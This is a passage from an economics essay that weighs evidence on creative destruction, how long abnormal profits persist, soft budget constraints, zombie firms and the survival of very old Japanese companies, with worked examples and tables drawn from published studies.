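Klenow himself has tried to measure that share. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, distinguish three sources of growth. A firm can take over a product by making a better version than its current producer (creative destruction), improve a product it already sells, or create a product that is new to the market. Slides for a 2017 talk on the research illustrate the first two with the Boeing 777, which counted as creative destruction when it took sales from the Airbus A340 and as an improvement of Boeing's own range when it took sales from the 747.

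Nobody records these events for the whole economy, so Garcia-Macia and colleagues infer them from the jobs at all private US firms outside farming, with a few sectors such as education and mining left out, between 1983 and 2013. In their model, better products sell more and need more workers, which means that each source of growth leaves its own traces in employment:

- Creative destruction makes employment jump. A firm that takes over a rival's product grows a great deal at once, and the rival shrinks or closes.
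- Improving one's own products leads to small changes. Successful firms grow a little, and the others shrink slowly as rising wages make their old products less profitable. In a simulation with no other source of growth, no firm lost more than about a quarter of its jobs in five years.
- New products make the total number of products grow. Average firm size was steady at 22 to 24 employees, so the researchers infer this growth from the rise in total employment.

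Real firms fit neither of the first two patterns alone. The working paper behind the article (2016, revised 2018) reports that 32% to 36% of all job creation came from existing firms that less than tripled in size over five years, far more than creative destruction alone would produce. Many firms also lost most of their jobs, which shouldn't happen if firms only improve their own products.

Exit rates are another clue. If firms lost products only to rivals, and large firms were large because they had many products, a large firm would close only if it lost all of them in the same period. The large firms in the data are about 16 times the size of the small ones, so their exit rate should be the small firms' rate raised to the 16th power, or practically zero. In fact, about 6% of large firms and 8% of small ones exit each year. Large firms must therefore owe much of their size to having better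 products instead of more of them. ("Large" here only means above the average of some 23 employees.)

### From probabilities to shares of growth

The researchers chose the probabilities of each event so that simulated firms matched the real ones as closely as possible. For 1983 to 1993, they estimate that a firm improved any given product of its own within five years with a probability of 69%. In the other 31% of cases, a competitor took the product over. Each improvement added about 24% to the product's weight in the economy, whoever made it. New products appeared at a rate of 11.8% of the existing number, but were only 0.31 times as good. Apart from a small loss from products that firms drop, growth over five years then follows from

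(1 + growth)³ = 1 + 0.69 × 0.24 + 0.31 × 0.24 + 0.118 × 0.31

The three products on the right are improvements to a firm's own products, creative destruction and new products. With unrounded figures they come to 0.169, 0.075 and 0.037. The cube root of 1.281 is 1.086, which is growth of 8.6% in five years or 1.66% a year, the rate in the official statistics. (The exponent of 3 comes from an assumption about how readily customers switch between products.) Repeating the calculation for each decade gives these shares:

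| | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth per year | 1.66% | 2.30% | 1.32% |
| Share from firms improving their own products | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| Share from creative destruction | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Share from new products | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| Share from firms less than five years old, by any route | 32% | 22% | 20% |

The working paper's summary attributes around 25% of growth to creative destruction. The abstract of the published article gives no percentages, but it draws the same conclusions from the same data, that most growth comes from incumbents and that their improvements to their own products matter more than creative destruction. A 2015 draft, which covered only manufacturing from 1963 to 2002, had already attributed most growth to incumbents and to better versions of existing products. The finding is therefore not limited to one period or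 sector, although the same team wrote all the versions.

As fewer firms entered, growth came to depend more on incumbents. Improvements to firms' own products added about 1.0 percentage point a year in both the first decade and the last. The contribution from creative destruction, in which a new producer takes over an existing product, fell from 0.45 points to 0.29, and the contribution from new products fell from 0.22 to 0.06. On these estimates, these two declines account for nearly all of the slowdown between those decades.

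The probabilities also imply how long a firm keeps a product. If a competitor takes over 31% of products within five years, the yearly rate is 7.1% and half of all products have changed hands after about nine years. In the later period, 2003 to 2013, the five-year loss is 23% and the half-life is about 13 years. A firm with several products can lose one and survive.

### Doubts about the estimate

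One estimate suggests that the model is too simple. In all three decades, the chance that an entrant takes over a product that no incumbent has improved is estimated at 100%. Taken literally, this means that every product in America improves every five years, and that any firm that fails to improve its own product will lose it. That is hard to believe of products such as salt, which can stay the same for 20 years.

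The split between creative destruction and firms' own improvements also depends on assuming that both bring equally large gains. Case studies by the management scholar Clayton Christensen suggest that big advances tend to come from new firms. If taking over another firm's product brought twice the gain of improving one's own, and the other estimates for 1983 to 1993 stayed the same, creative destruction would account for 42% of growth instead of 27%.

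Official growth figures may be biased in the same direction. Aghion, Klenow and others point out that when a product disappears, statisticians often assume that its quality-adjusted price would have changed as much as those of surviving products. This misses some growth if the product disappeared because a much better one replaced it. If the missing growth were half a percentage point a year, and all of it came from creative destruction, the share for 1983 to 1993 would rise to about 44%.

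Mergers distort the result the other way. The main estimates include jobs that move between firms through acquisitions, so when a company buys a competitor of its own size, its employment appears to double and the competitor's appears to fall to zero. The model counts this as creative destruction, even if the buyer changed only the name of the business it bought.

In *Innovative Growth Accounting*, Klenow and Huiyu Li later used data on the plants that each firm opens, closes and expands. They credited firms up to five years old with almost half of productivity growth, which is around three times those firms' share of employment and well above the 20% to 32% in the table. But they too found that most growth came from firms improving their own products. The two results are compatible because a three-year-old restaurant chain that improves its restaurants counts towards both.

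The disagreement over what declining turnover means is harder to resolve. Decker and colleagues found that US businesses respond less to differences in productivity than they used to, and concluded that this had slowed growth. *The Reallocation Myth* (2018) disputes the wider view that growth depends on moving resources from less to more productive firms. If reallocation had been making the economy more efficient, the gaps in what firms earn on their resources should have narrowed, but the paper reports that they have not. This doesn't prove that reallocation is unimportant, because new gaps may keep replacing the old ones.

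### How much growth comes from replacement

A reasonable estimate is that firms taking over each other's products accounted for about a quarter of US productivity growth since the 1980s, and plausible corrections could raise this to somewhat over 40%. Most of the rest came from firms improving what they already sold. The share from firms taking products from each other is probably lower in manufacturing, since plant openings and closings contributed only about 6% of productivity growth there when entrants are compared with survivors in the same year. It is far higher in retail and car repair.

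Even a quarter overstates the replacement of owners. Creative destruction includes cases where one incumbent takes a product from another, and both may stay in business. Entrants taking over existing products added only about 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth between 2003 and 2013, and some of the firms that lost those products had others to sell. Studies of plants have a bias in the opposite direction, because they count a factory as a survivor when it is sold. If the new owner then makes it more productive, the gain appears in the within term, even though the old owner has gone.

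None of these methods shows why a firm improved. Competition may well cause much of the productivity growth inside existing firms, but that growth doesn't change who owns them.

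## Measuring how long abnormal profits last

Competition can reduce a firm's profits long before it closes the firm. If most companies earn 5% on their assets, one that earns 15% attracts imitators, who push its prices down, while one that earns 1% loses investors and has to improve, shrink or close. If markets select strongly, unusually high or low profits should soon return to normal. The American evidence is mixed. Most of the effect of a good or bad year is gone within a year, but many large companies seem to settle permanently above or below the normal rate of profit.

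In *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), Dennis Mueller studied the 1,000 largest US manufacturers of 1950 and 1972 and found lasting differences in profitability. In the chapter *The persistence of profits above the norm*, he cites the economist George Stigler, who thought nobody could judge how competitive a market economy is without knowing whether profit rates tend towards a single level. Most later studies use a version of Mueller's model.

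### Temporary and permanent gaps

Let a firm's gap be the difference between its return on assets and the normal return, as a percentage of the normal return. If the normal return is 5%, a firm earning 7% has a gap of +40% and a firm earning 3% has a gap of −40%. A gap below −100% means that the firm is losing money. The model is

this year's gap = constant + λ × last year's gap + chance

Each firm has its own constant and its own λ, which is the share of last year's gap that carries over. To find the level at which the gap settles, leave out chance and set this year's gap equal to last year's:

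long-run gap = constant / (1 − λ)

The distance between the actual gap and the long-run gap shrinks by a factor of λ each year, so

half-life of the temporary part = ln 0.5 / ln λ

This gives one year if λ is 0.5 and about three years if λ is 0.8. Three hypothetical firms that all start 60% above the norm show why λ alone is not enough:

| Year | Constant 0, λ = 0.5 | Constant 20%, λ = 0.5 | Constant 0, λ = 0.8 |
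|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 48% |
| 3 | 8% | 43% | 31% |
| 10 | 0% | 40% | 6% |

The firm with a constant of 20% loses its temporary profits quickly but keeps two-thirds of its lead permanently. The firm with a λ of 0.8 looks more sheltered in the first few years but eventually loses almost all of its lead.

λ has the same role here as the share carried over each year in the earlier formula for inheritance, so only the removal of firms with low constants has a lasting effect.

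A low λ does not prove selection either. Geroski and Jacquemin (1988), in *The Persistence of Profits*, point out that the threat of entry or imitation can affect profits even if neither happens. An incumbent that fears a new competitor may cut its prices, which eliminates its high profits even though no firm enters or leaves the market.

### Estimates of λ

Average estimates for large companies are mostly below 0.5. Puziak reports both the figures from Geroski and Jacquemin's study and a 1990 estimate by Mueller that is much lower than his earlier one. The half-lives follow from the formula.

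| Study | Firms | Average λ | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller, 1986 | United States | 0.49 | 12 months |
| Mueller, 1990 | United States | 0.18 | 5 months |
| Geroski and Jacquemin | United Kingdom | 0.49 | 12 months |
| Geroski and Jacquemin | France and West Germany | 0.41 | 9 months |

Mueller's two figures are not directly comparable, because he measured profits relative to the norm in 1986 and used the plain return on capital in 1990. Even at 0.49, only about 3% of a temporary gap remains after five years.

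Permanent gaps could come from a firm's industry or from the firm itself. McGahan and Porter (1999), in *The Persistence of Shocks to Profitability*, separated the two for a large sample of US companies from 1981 to 1994. Industry effects lasted longer than those from the parent company or the particular business. An owner may therefore earn high profits for a long time mainly by being in the right industry, which is not evidence of selection between competitors. But Cubbin and Geroski (1987), in *The Convergence of Profits in the Long Run*, followed 217 large British firms from 1951 to 1977 and found that most had profit histories quite unlike those of others in the same industry.

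### The largest manufacturers of 1950

Most studies of profit persistence include only firms that survived the whole period, which can bias the result. Gschwandtner (2004), in *Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run*, therefore compared 85 survivors from 1950 to 1999 with 72 firms that were among the 500 largest US manufacturers in 1950 and later exited. She divided each sample into thirds by average profit in the first three years:

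| Starting profit | Survivors, start | Survivors, long run | Exiting firms, start | Exiting firms, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest third | +47% | +35% | +45% | +9% |
| Middle third | +5% | +9% | −5% | −19% |
| Lowest third | −30% | −14% | −37% | −41% |

The average λ was 0.34 for survivors and about 0.2 for exiting firms, so temporary gaps faded quickly in both samples. But Gschwandtner's tests clearly rejected the idea that all the firms were converging on the same profit rate. Of the survivors, 26% had a long-run gap significantly above zero and 13% had one significantly below. Among exiting firms, 12.5% were significantly above and 37.5% significantly below.

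A study of survivors alone would have exaggerated how long high profits last. About 37% of the 500 firms survived. If the two samples represent the rest, the most profitable third of all 500 went from about 46% above the norm to 19% above it, compared with 35% for survivors alone. Such a study would also have made low profits look easier to escape than they are, because the weakest exiting firms never recovered. *'Oscillate Wildly'*, a company-level study published by the Bank of England, found that high profitability persists more than low profitability in every industry, but some of the low profits may have ended because the firms exited. The study also notes that companies respond to shocks by changing their employment, dividends and investment, which is adaptation.

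Gschwandtner's figures also allow a rough selection differential for profit. Survivors started 7% above the norm on average, and exiting firms started almost exactly at it. With about 63% of the firms exiting, the differential is

0.63 × 7% = 4.4% of the normal return, over 49 years

If the normal return is 5%, the exits raised the average return by about a fifth of a percentage point in half a century. Profits in the early 1950s poorly predicted which companies would still exist in 1999. Over their whole recorded lives, the exiting firms' profits averaged 18% below the norm and the survivors' 10% above, so the difference mostly developed later. Weak profits seem to have preceded many exits. But most exits were mergers or acquisitions, and Gschwandtner thinks some firms attracted buyers because their profits were high.

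The samples leave out many firms. If λ is 1, a shock never fades and the long-run gap has no meaning, so Gschwandtner kept only firms whose profits passed a test for returning to a stable level. The test often misses such firms when their records are short, and it excluded a great many of the firms that exited. It may also have excluded the firms with the most persistent profits. Her results for the original 187 survivors were similar, which is some reassurance about the survivors' half of the comparison.

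### Whether profits have become less persistent

*Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US* (Gschwandtner, 2004) splits the half-century into four overlapping periods. New companies could enter the sample from one period to the next, but each sample contains only firms that survived that period. The table gives the average gap in the first three years, followed by the long-run gap.

| Period | Average λ | Highest third | Lowest third | Firms with a long-run gap below −100% |
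|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1972 | 0.22 | +39% to +15% | −41% to −34% | 3% |
| 1960–1980 | 0.18 | +73% to +42% | −137% to −39% | 4% |
| 1970–1990 | 0.02 | +95% to +43% | −233% to −61% | 15% |
| 1980–1999 | 0.04 | +106% to +70% | −165% to −84% | 15% |

Gschwandtner concludes from the fall in λ that competition became stronger after the United States opened up to foreign trade, then weakened slightly in the last period. The long-run gaps suggest a different conclusion, because although temporary profits had almost stopped carrying over from one year to the next by the 1980s, the most profitable third of firms was heading for a permanent lead more than four times as large as in the 1950s and 1960s.

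Both trends are somewhat uncertain. Many firms in the later periods have a negative λ, meaning that a good year tends to precede a bad one, and these values offset positive ones in the average. Estimates from only 20 years also tend to be too low (a true λ of 0.3 is estimated at about 0.2), though this affects all four periods. The gaps may have widened partly because of arithmetic, since each gap is divided by the normal return. A firm that earns 8% is 60% above a norm of 5% but 167% above a norm of 3%. Gschwandtner's norm is the median of all companies in her database, which covered 677 firms in its smallest year and 10,710 in its largest, so the kind of company it represents probably also changed.

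The last column fits least well with strong selection. In the final period, 14 of 92 companies were heading for permanent losses, yet all 14 survived the full 20 years. Some may have been healthier than they look. A company that earns 4% on its assets in 18 years and loses 40% of them to write-offs in each of the other two makes a loss on average, although it could pay its bills nearly all the time.

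Management researchers use a stricter test than a return above the norm. In *Sustained competitive advantage*, Wiggins and Ruefli (2002) looked for superior economic performance among 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years. Very few firms achieved it, and it very rarely lasted long. Their later article, *Schumpeter's ghost*, found in two large samples that an advantage had become significantly harder to sustain.

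Long runs at the top can be rare even if performance is quite persistent from year to year. If a firm in the top group has an 85% chance of staying there each year, only about 20% of top firms stay there for ten years, and about 4% for 20. Leaving the top group is also very different from failing, since the firm may still earn more than most.

It is also unclear whether leads are steadily getting shorter. Baaij, De Jong and Van Dalen (2008) describe the research on changes over time as mixed, and cite a 2003 study by McNamara, Vaaler and Devers that found cycles. Using a model based on data for 4,000 US firms over three decades, the management scholar Phebo Wibbens estimates that a competitive advantage lasts 18 years on average, according to Workplace Insight (2019). The model distinguishes operating resources from "higher-order" ones such as good planning or the ability to innovate. If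 advantages end at a constant rate, an average of 18 years means that half have ended after about 12 years. In a 20-year study, such a slow decline could easily look like a permanent gap.

### How accounts distort profits

Franklin Fisher and John McGowan argued in 1983 that accounting rates of return are a poor measure of economic returns, and other economists disputed this the following year. One problem with accounting rates is that firms usually record research and advertising as costs of the current year, even if the spending brings in money for a decade.

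Suppose a drug company has $1 billion of assets on its books and earns $100 million a year, a return of 10%. If its past research is worth another $500 million, and it spends just enough each year to keep that value constant, its true return is 6.7%. If a normal return is 5%, the company appears to earn 100% more than normal when it really earns 33% more. This error recurs every year, so it becomes part of the model's estimate of the firm's permanent advantage.

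Takeovers can distort the figures in the opposite direction. Mueller found that mergers lowered the profitability of companies that had been earning more than normal, and did not make the combined firms more profitable than their parts. If the drug company pays $1 billion for a business that earns $50 million, its recorded return falls from 10% to 7.5%, although neither business has become less profitable. Companies buying others at full price may explain part of the movement back to normal in long profit records.

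Gschwandtner's measure deducts interest payments but divides by all assets, including those financed with debt. Two equally profitable businesses can therefore have different measured returns if one borrows more. She could add the interest back only for 1980 to 1999, and doing so made no significant difference.

### Market power or better firms

Mueller found that companies with lasting high profits had large market shares and sold products that customers could not easily replace with a rival's. One explanation is that these companies are protected from competition. Another, associated with the economist Harold Demsetz, is that they became large and profitable because they were better, in which case their lasting profits are a result of selection.

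In the model in *The Dynamics of Wealth, Profit and Sustainable Advantage*, profits can last without a monopoly because firms differ in what they can do, and it takes time and money to expand or to adapt resources to a new use. *Competitive heterogeneity, cohorts, and persistent advantage* compares firms after a change in the regulation of their industry. The best incumbents kept their profit advantage longer than the best entrants. The incumbents' experience may have helped them, but so may customers' reluctance to switch.

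Growth is a better test of market selection than profit, because a superior firm contributes to selection only if it takes business from others. Bottazzi and colleagues found little sign that superior firms were doing this among Italian and French manufacturers.

Data on the largest American companies seem to give more support to the idea that markets select among firms. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average markup, the percentage by which price exceeds the cost of one more unit, rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median firm's markup hardly changed. The average rose because the highest markups increased and firms with high markups gained market share. That gain in share is selection through growth, but it favours high markups, which can come from low costs or high prices. The size of the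 rise is also disputed. James Traina found in 2018 that it is much smaller if costs include marketing and management.

Business began concentrating in large companies much earlier. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that the largest 1% of US corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% in the 2010s. Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and output also grew faster in these industries. The paper's explanation is that large scale has become more of an advantage. The faster growth in output fits this explanation better than it fits a general decline in competition, because a monopolist normally raises its price by selling less. The growth does not rule out market power, since a firm may grow large by being efficient and then use its position to keep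 others out.

Whichever explanation is right, the owner of a company with a lasting lead can spend some of its profit on other aims and still match the normal return, as long as the spending does not weaken whatever produces the profit. Gschwandtner's most profitable survivors had long-run returns 35% above normal. If the normal return is 5%, a firm with that lead and $1 billion of assets would earn $67.5 million a year, of which the owner could spend $17.5 million on other aims.

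## Finding firms that are shielded from exit

Some companies last for decades without covering their costs, as 14 of the 92 in Gschwandtner's final period seemed likely to do. One possible reason is that someone else pays for their losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term soft budget constraint in 1979 for a firm's expectation that someone will cover its losses rather than let it fail. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) described the constraint as softer the more likely a firm thinks a rescue is. He studied the socialist economies of Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, but also saw some symptoms in mixed economies.

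### Hungary's state firms

Kornai and Matits (1984), in *Softness of the Budget Constraint*, list four ways a state can soften a firm's budget constraint. It can pay subsidies, waive or postpone taxes, allow loans that nobody insists on collecting, or let official prices rise with the firm's costs. Managers' expectation of rescue comes from what they have seen happen to many firms over many years, so one rescue does not make the constraint soft.

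They tested the idea on the accounts of all Hungarian state firms from 1975 to 1980. For each firm they calculated an "original" profit, roughly what it would have earned that year without state taxes or subsidies. In 1980, 24% of the 1,636 firms made an original loss. After all taxes and subsidies, only 0.18%, or about three firms, made a loss. In industry, the correlation between profitability before and after taxes and subsidies was −0.01, so the first was no help in predicting the second. In agriculture the correlation was 0.73, perhaps because state farms operated alongside cooperatives and private plots run by people who cared about profit.

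Firms rarely closed. Over five years, the number that the authorities liquidated or merged was 6.5% of the number that lasted throughout, which is an exit rate of about 1.3% a year. Yet more than 20% of firms had permanently negative original profits. The few firms that disappeared were often the better ones. Kornai and Matits compared them with long-term survivors in several branches of industry in 1978 and 1979, and in seven of nine comparisons the firms about to disappear had been more profitable. In light industry in 1978 they earned 21.5% on their assets, against 8.8% for survivors. At the economy-wide exit rate, the selection differential for profitability would have been

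0.013 × (8.8 − 21.5) = −0.17 percentage points a year

These averages come from very few firms, since only about 26 a year ceased to exist between 1976 and 1982. Hungarian prices were also distorted, and Kornai and Matits do not claim that original profit measures efficiency. But they found no sign of selection through growth either. A firm's original profitability in 1975 had a correlation of −0.03 with its investment one year later and 0.03 with its investment two years later.

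Hungary then hardened the budget constraint quickly. Kornai reports in *The Evolution of Financial Discipline under the Post-Socialist System* that subsidies fell from 12% of GDP to under 3%. Courts announced 141 liquidation proceedings in 1989 and 2,227 in 1992, when there were more than 10,000 filings.

When subsidies were cut, firms that could no longer get money from the state stopped paying their suppliers, so a healthy supplier could be keeping a failing customer alive. In late 1991, this involuntary credit was about a third larger than all bank lending to enterprises. By April 1992, 1,143 firms were owed 197 billion forints in large overdue bills. The total had fallen to 104 billion forints by the end of 1992, and Kornai thinks the wave of bankruptcies helped reduce it.

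### Why a lender rescues a bad project

Governments have political reasons for rescuing firms, such as avoiding unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows that a lender who cares only about money may rescue them too.

In their model, every project needs one unit of capital to start. A good project finishes after one period and returns more than it cost. A poor project has produced nothing by then and needs a second unit to finish. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after it has spent the first unit. Suppose a completed poor project returns 1.2:

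| Bank's choice after the first period | Total spent | Return | Bank's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Pay for completion | 2 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

The bank can't recover the first unit, so spending one more to get 1.2 back is worthwhile, although the project as a whole loses 0.8. The bank would like to announce in advance that it will never refinance anyone, but the entrepreneur can do the same calculation and won't believe it. If she gains personally from finishing a project and loses from an early stop, she applies for the loan because she expects the bank to rescue her.

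The bank may still be willing to lend. If three projects in four are good and return 1.5, it earns an average of 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.175 per project. If the owners of poor projects stayed away, it would earn 0.5 on every project it financed.

Dividing credit between banks can keep poor projects away. Suppose the first bank has only one unit to lend, so a second bank must pay for completion. A poor project's return depends on how closely the first bank supervises it, which the second bank cannot see. In a made-up example, the project pays 3 if it succeeds, and achieving a success probability of a requires supervision that costs 1.875a². A single bank financing the whole project would choose a probability of 80%. It would expect to receive 2.4 and spend 1.2 on supervision, leaving the 1.2 shown in the table.

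A second bank that expected an 80% chance of success would ask for 1.25 out of the 3, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. But the first bank would then keep only 1.75 if the project succeeded, and would supervise only enough to give it a 47% chance. Knowing this, the second bank would have to ask for 2.14. The first bank would then supervise even less, lowering the chance to 23%, and the second bank would need 4.4, which is more than the project can pay. No deal is possible, so the threat to stop is credible and the entrepreneur does not apply.

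The drawback is that some excellent projects are also slow. Dewatripont and Maskin show that the hard budget constraint in a market of small banks may deter these as well as wasteful ones, leaving only quick, moderately profitable projects. A market of large banks finances both kinds of slow project, and everyone can be better off under it if the excellent ones earn enough. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this could help explain why German and Japanese companies seemed less focused on short-term results than American and British ones.

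### Tests for zombie firms

Company accounts do not record expectations, so researchers look for firms that should have failed by now. They usually define a zombie firm as one that stays open even though its profits have not covered its interest payments for several years. The best-known study instead identified zombies by their unusually cheap credit.

After Japan's property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, large banks often pretended to restructure loans that their customers could not repay, and officials went along with this. To find the firms that the banks were supporting, Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap's *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* calculates the lowest interest that a sound borrower could plausibly have paid. If a firm had ¥6 billion of short-term loans and ¥4 billion of long-term loans, and the best available rates were 2% and 3%, its minimum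 would be ¥240 million. A firm that paid only ¥150 million must have had help. Chicago Booth's *Zombie Lending in Japan* calls this definition conservative because it detects only firms with extraordinary amounts of support.

In a 2018 study of OECD countries, Müge Adalet McGowan, Dan Andrews and Valentine Millot counted a firm as a zombie if it was at least ten years old and its profits had been smaller than its interest payments for three years in a row. Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann of the Bank for International Settlements applied the same test to listed companies in 14 advanced economies. Their narrower version also requires that investors value the company's assets less highly than those of the median firm in its industry. This excludes companies that are losing money on projects investors expect to become profitable.

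| Study | Sign of a zombie | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Caballero and colleagues | Interest below the plausible minimum | 5% to 15% of listed Japanese firms until 1993, over 25% from 1995 |
| Adalet McGowan and colleagues | Ten years old, interest not covered for three years | In 2013, about 28% of capital in Greece, 19% in Italy and 16% in Spain |
| Banerjee and Hofmann, broad | The same | About 2% of listed firms in the late 1980s, 12% in 2016 |
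| Banerjee and Hofmann, narrow | The same, with low market value | About 1% in the late 1980s, 6% in 2016 |

Adding investors' expectations to the definition halves the count of zombie firms for 2016. The Japanese figures are just as sensitive to the definition used. *Empirical Analysis of Lending Relationships of Japanese Banks and Zombie Firms* (2015) reports that Fukuda and Nakamura found in 2011 that the interest test labels many profitable firms as zombies, particularly after 2000. Very safe companies can also borrow at low interest rates, so Fukuda and Nakamura added profitability to the definition.

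A rise in interest rates also affects the tests differently. A company with $200 million of floating-rate debt and annual profits of $10 million can cover its interest at 4%, when it owes $8 million a year, but not at 6%, when it owes $12 million. If rates stay at 6% for three years, the coverage test classifies it as a zombie, even though nobody has started to subsidise it. In June 2024, after rates had risen sharply, the Associated Press counted nearly 7,000 listed companies worldwide, about 2,000 of them American, that had failed for three years to earn enough to pay their interest. The count measures how many firms are vulnerable, but some of them will fail later, so it cannot be used as a count of shielded firms.

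Zombies can harm healthy firms by holding on to workers and customers. This keeps wages up and prices down, which reduces the profits that would otherwise attract new firms. Caballero and colleagues found less job creation, less job destruction and lower productivity in Japanese industries with many zombies. They also found that when zombies increased, other firms invested less and their employment grew more slowly. Using international data, Banerjee and Hofmann estimated that when the narrow zombie share in an industry rose by one percentage point, healthy firms' investment rate fell by about one point, or 17% of its average, and their employment growth fell by about a quarter of a point.

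These estimates probably include some effects of downturns themselves. If demand for an industry's products falls, its weak firms can no longer cover their interest and its healthy firms invest less, even if neither group affects the other.

### State owners

A state can keep lending to a failing firm it owns for longer than any bank would. In *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, Guriev explains why officials keep such firms afloat even when selling them would be better. A sale would reveal the loss and count as a failure of the official in charge, so the official prefers to spend more and hope for a recovery. This support gives state firms a competitive advantage over private firms that is unrelated to productivity.

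China shows how much this can depend on size. From the late 1990s, under the slogan "grasp the large, let go of the small", its government closed or sold many small state firms and combined large ones into groups that it continued to control. In a 2015 paper, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song found that between 1998 and 2007, output per worker in the remaining industrial state firms caught up with that in private firms, but output per unit of capital stayed lower. They attribute about a fifth of industrial productivity growth in those years to the state-sector reforms.

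Removing small firms' protection from exit evidently allowed a good deal of selection. But the large firms also improved while the state still owned them, which is adaptation. We would expect their low output per unit of capital if they could still borrow on easy terms.

### Bailouts and what happens to the owners

The US government's rescue of the car industry in 2009 kept the businesses going but replaced their owners. It put about $80 billion into the carmakers and their finance companies, and General Motors and Chrysler both went through bankruptcy. The Treasury received about 61% of the new General Motors, and the old shareholders lost almost everything. Fiat took over Chrysler's management and later bought the whole company. A study would count both companies as survivors if it tracked plants or brands, but as exits if it tracked owners.

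Pandemic support protected the owners too. The US government lent small businesses about $800 billion and later forgave most of it. Permanent deaths of American establishments rose by only about 10% in 2020, despite a severe shutdown, and were almost back to their 2019 level a year later. Deaths have since risen, but the rise cannot be attributed to the end of support, because the wave of new businesses would have raised deaths anyway. In France, business failures dropped from about 51,000 in 2019 to under 30,000 in 2021, then passed 60,000 in 2024, which suggests that support postponed many failures.

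Some governments have since taken a more direct role in individual companies. In April 2025 the British parliament gave ministers emergency powers over British Steel's works at Scunthorpe, after its Chinese owner, Jingye, planned to shut the blast furnaces. Jingye still legally owned the plant at that point but could no longer decide whether it stayed open. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, which had lost nearly $19 billion the year before, paying with $8.9 billion in public funding that it had already awarded to the company.

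Qatar's state investment fund also joined a funding round for the AI developer Anthropic in 2025. That was an ordinary minority investment in a fast-growing company, so it is too early to call it a shield. On Kornai's definition, a state's stake softens the budget constraint only if managers expect more money when the firm gets into trouble. They have some reason to expect it if, as in Guriev's argument, a collapse would embarrass officials.

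### When a rescue weakens selection

A rescue can also save a firm that deserves to survive. Peek and Chakraborty, in *Lending to Unhealthy Firms*, distinguish financial distress, such as a low return on assets for the industry, from technical distress, which concerns how well the firm operates. They argue that some Japanese "zombies" may have been viable businesses with bad finances. If a loan allowed such a firm to invest or reorganise, the bank did not necessarily waste the money. Fukuda and Nakamura found that zombies recovered mainly through restructuring, which supports this defence, at least for the firms that used the time to restructure. Recessions make the problem worse, because a well-run firm with large debts can run out of cash when all its customers cut back at once. (They may kill badly run firms faster too, as Holm's tentative results for Denmark suggest.)

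The effect on selection depends on whom the rescuers choose. Take 1,000 firms with an average productivity of 100. Without rescues, 50 of them exit, with an average of 90. Now let someone save ten of the 50:

| Rescue | Exits | Average of exiting firms | Selection differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 90 | +0.53 |
| Ten firms averaging 100 | 40 | 87.5 | +0.52 |
| Ten firms averaging 90 | 40 | 90 | +0.42 |
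| Ten firms averaging 70 | 40 | 95 | +0.21 |

Saving a fifth of the exiting firms hardly affects selection if they are as productive as the average firm, but it eliminates 60% of the selection differential if they are the least productive of the 50. The number of rescues is therefore a poor guide to their effect on selection unless we also know how productive the rescued firms are, which zombie counts based on interest do not measure.

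Protection from exit probably explains only a little of why selection is weak among small and medium-sized American businesses. Closures raised the average productivity of plants making simple goods by 0.08% a year. Even if rescues had removed 60% of selection, closures without those rescues would have raised productivity by only 0.2% a year. In normal years, hardly anyone except the owner or a lenient bank rescues a plant with a dozen workers.

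The effect could be larger among listed companies. If 6% of them are zombies, as in Banerjee and Hofmann's narrow count, and these are 30% less productive than the rest, the exit of all the zombies would raise average productivity by 1.8%, counting every company equally. Over ten years, that is about 0.18% a year, roughly twice the gain from American plant closures. This is a generous estimate of the gain that shielding prevents, because some zombies recover and others are already exiting. In southern Europe after the financial crisis, where zombies held up to about a quarter of the capital, the loss may have been several times larger.

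A government that will not let one very large company close can remove most of the selection by closure in that company's size class. In the United States, closures of firms with 250 or more employees eliminate about 3,000 jobs a quarter. General Motors alone had about 90,000 American employees in 2009, equal to the number of jobs such closures eliminate in seven and a half years at the current rate. A protected company can still shrink, and its shareholders can still lose their ownership.

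## Explaining owners who survive without maximising profit

Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, dates from 578 and belonged to one family until 2006, when, according to INSEAD's *Kongō Gumi* (2023), it went into liquidation to pay its creditors. Takamatsu, a larger construction company, took over the business, which still builds temples under the old name. Japan for Sustainability's *Over 22,000 Japanese Companies Boast Histories of 100 Years or More* (2011) reports that the credit research company Teikoku Databank still ranked it as Japan's oldest firm in 2010, four years after the family lost it.

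Japan has many old firms, most of them too small to attract a government rescue. AI News' *46,708 Long-Standing 'Shinise' Companies Nationwide* (2026), an automated news summary, reports Teikoku Databank's count of firms more than 100 years old as 46,708 in December 2025, just over 3% of all firms. The count was 22,219 in 2010. Large numbers of firms founded in the early 20th century have been passing the 100-year mark, so the increase does not necessarily mean that firms are living longer. *From Textiles to Manga*, an article on Nippon.com, puts the number reaching 100 years in 2026 at 2,371.

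These counts suggest that roughly 2% to 3% of such firms exit each year. Asia Business Daily gives an earlier total of 45,284, apparently for September 2024, so the number rose by about 1,400 in 15 months. If firms turned 100 at the 2026 rate, between 950 and 1,550 others must have disappeared over that period. Few of these exits are bankruptcies. *日本企业破产数量创13年新高，百年老店加速倒下* (潘, 2026) reports that Teikoku Databank expects more than 160 bankruptcies among these firms in 2026, which would be a record but only about 0.3% of the total.

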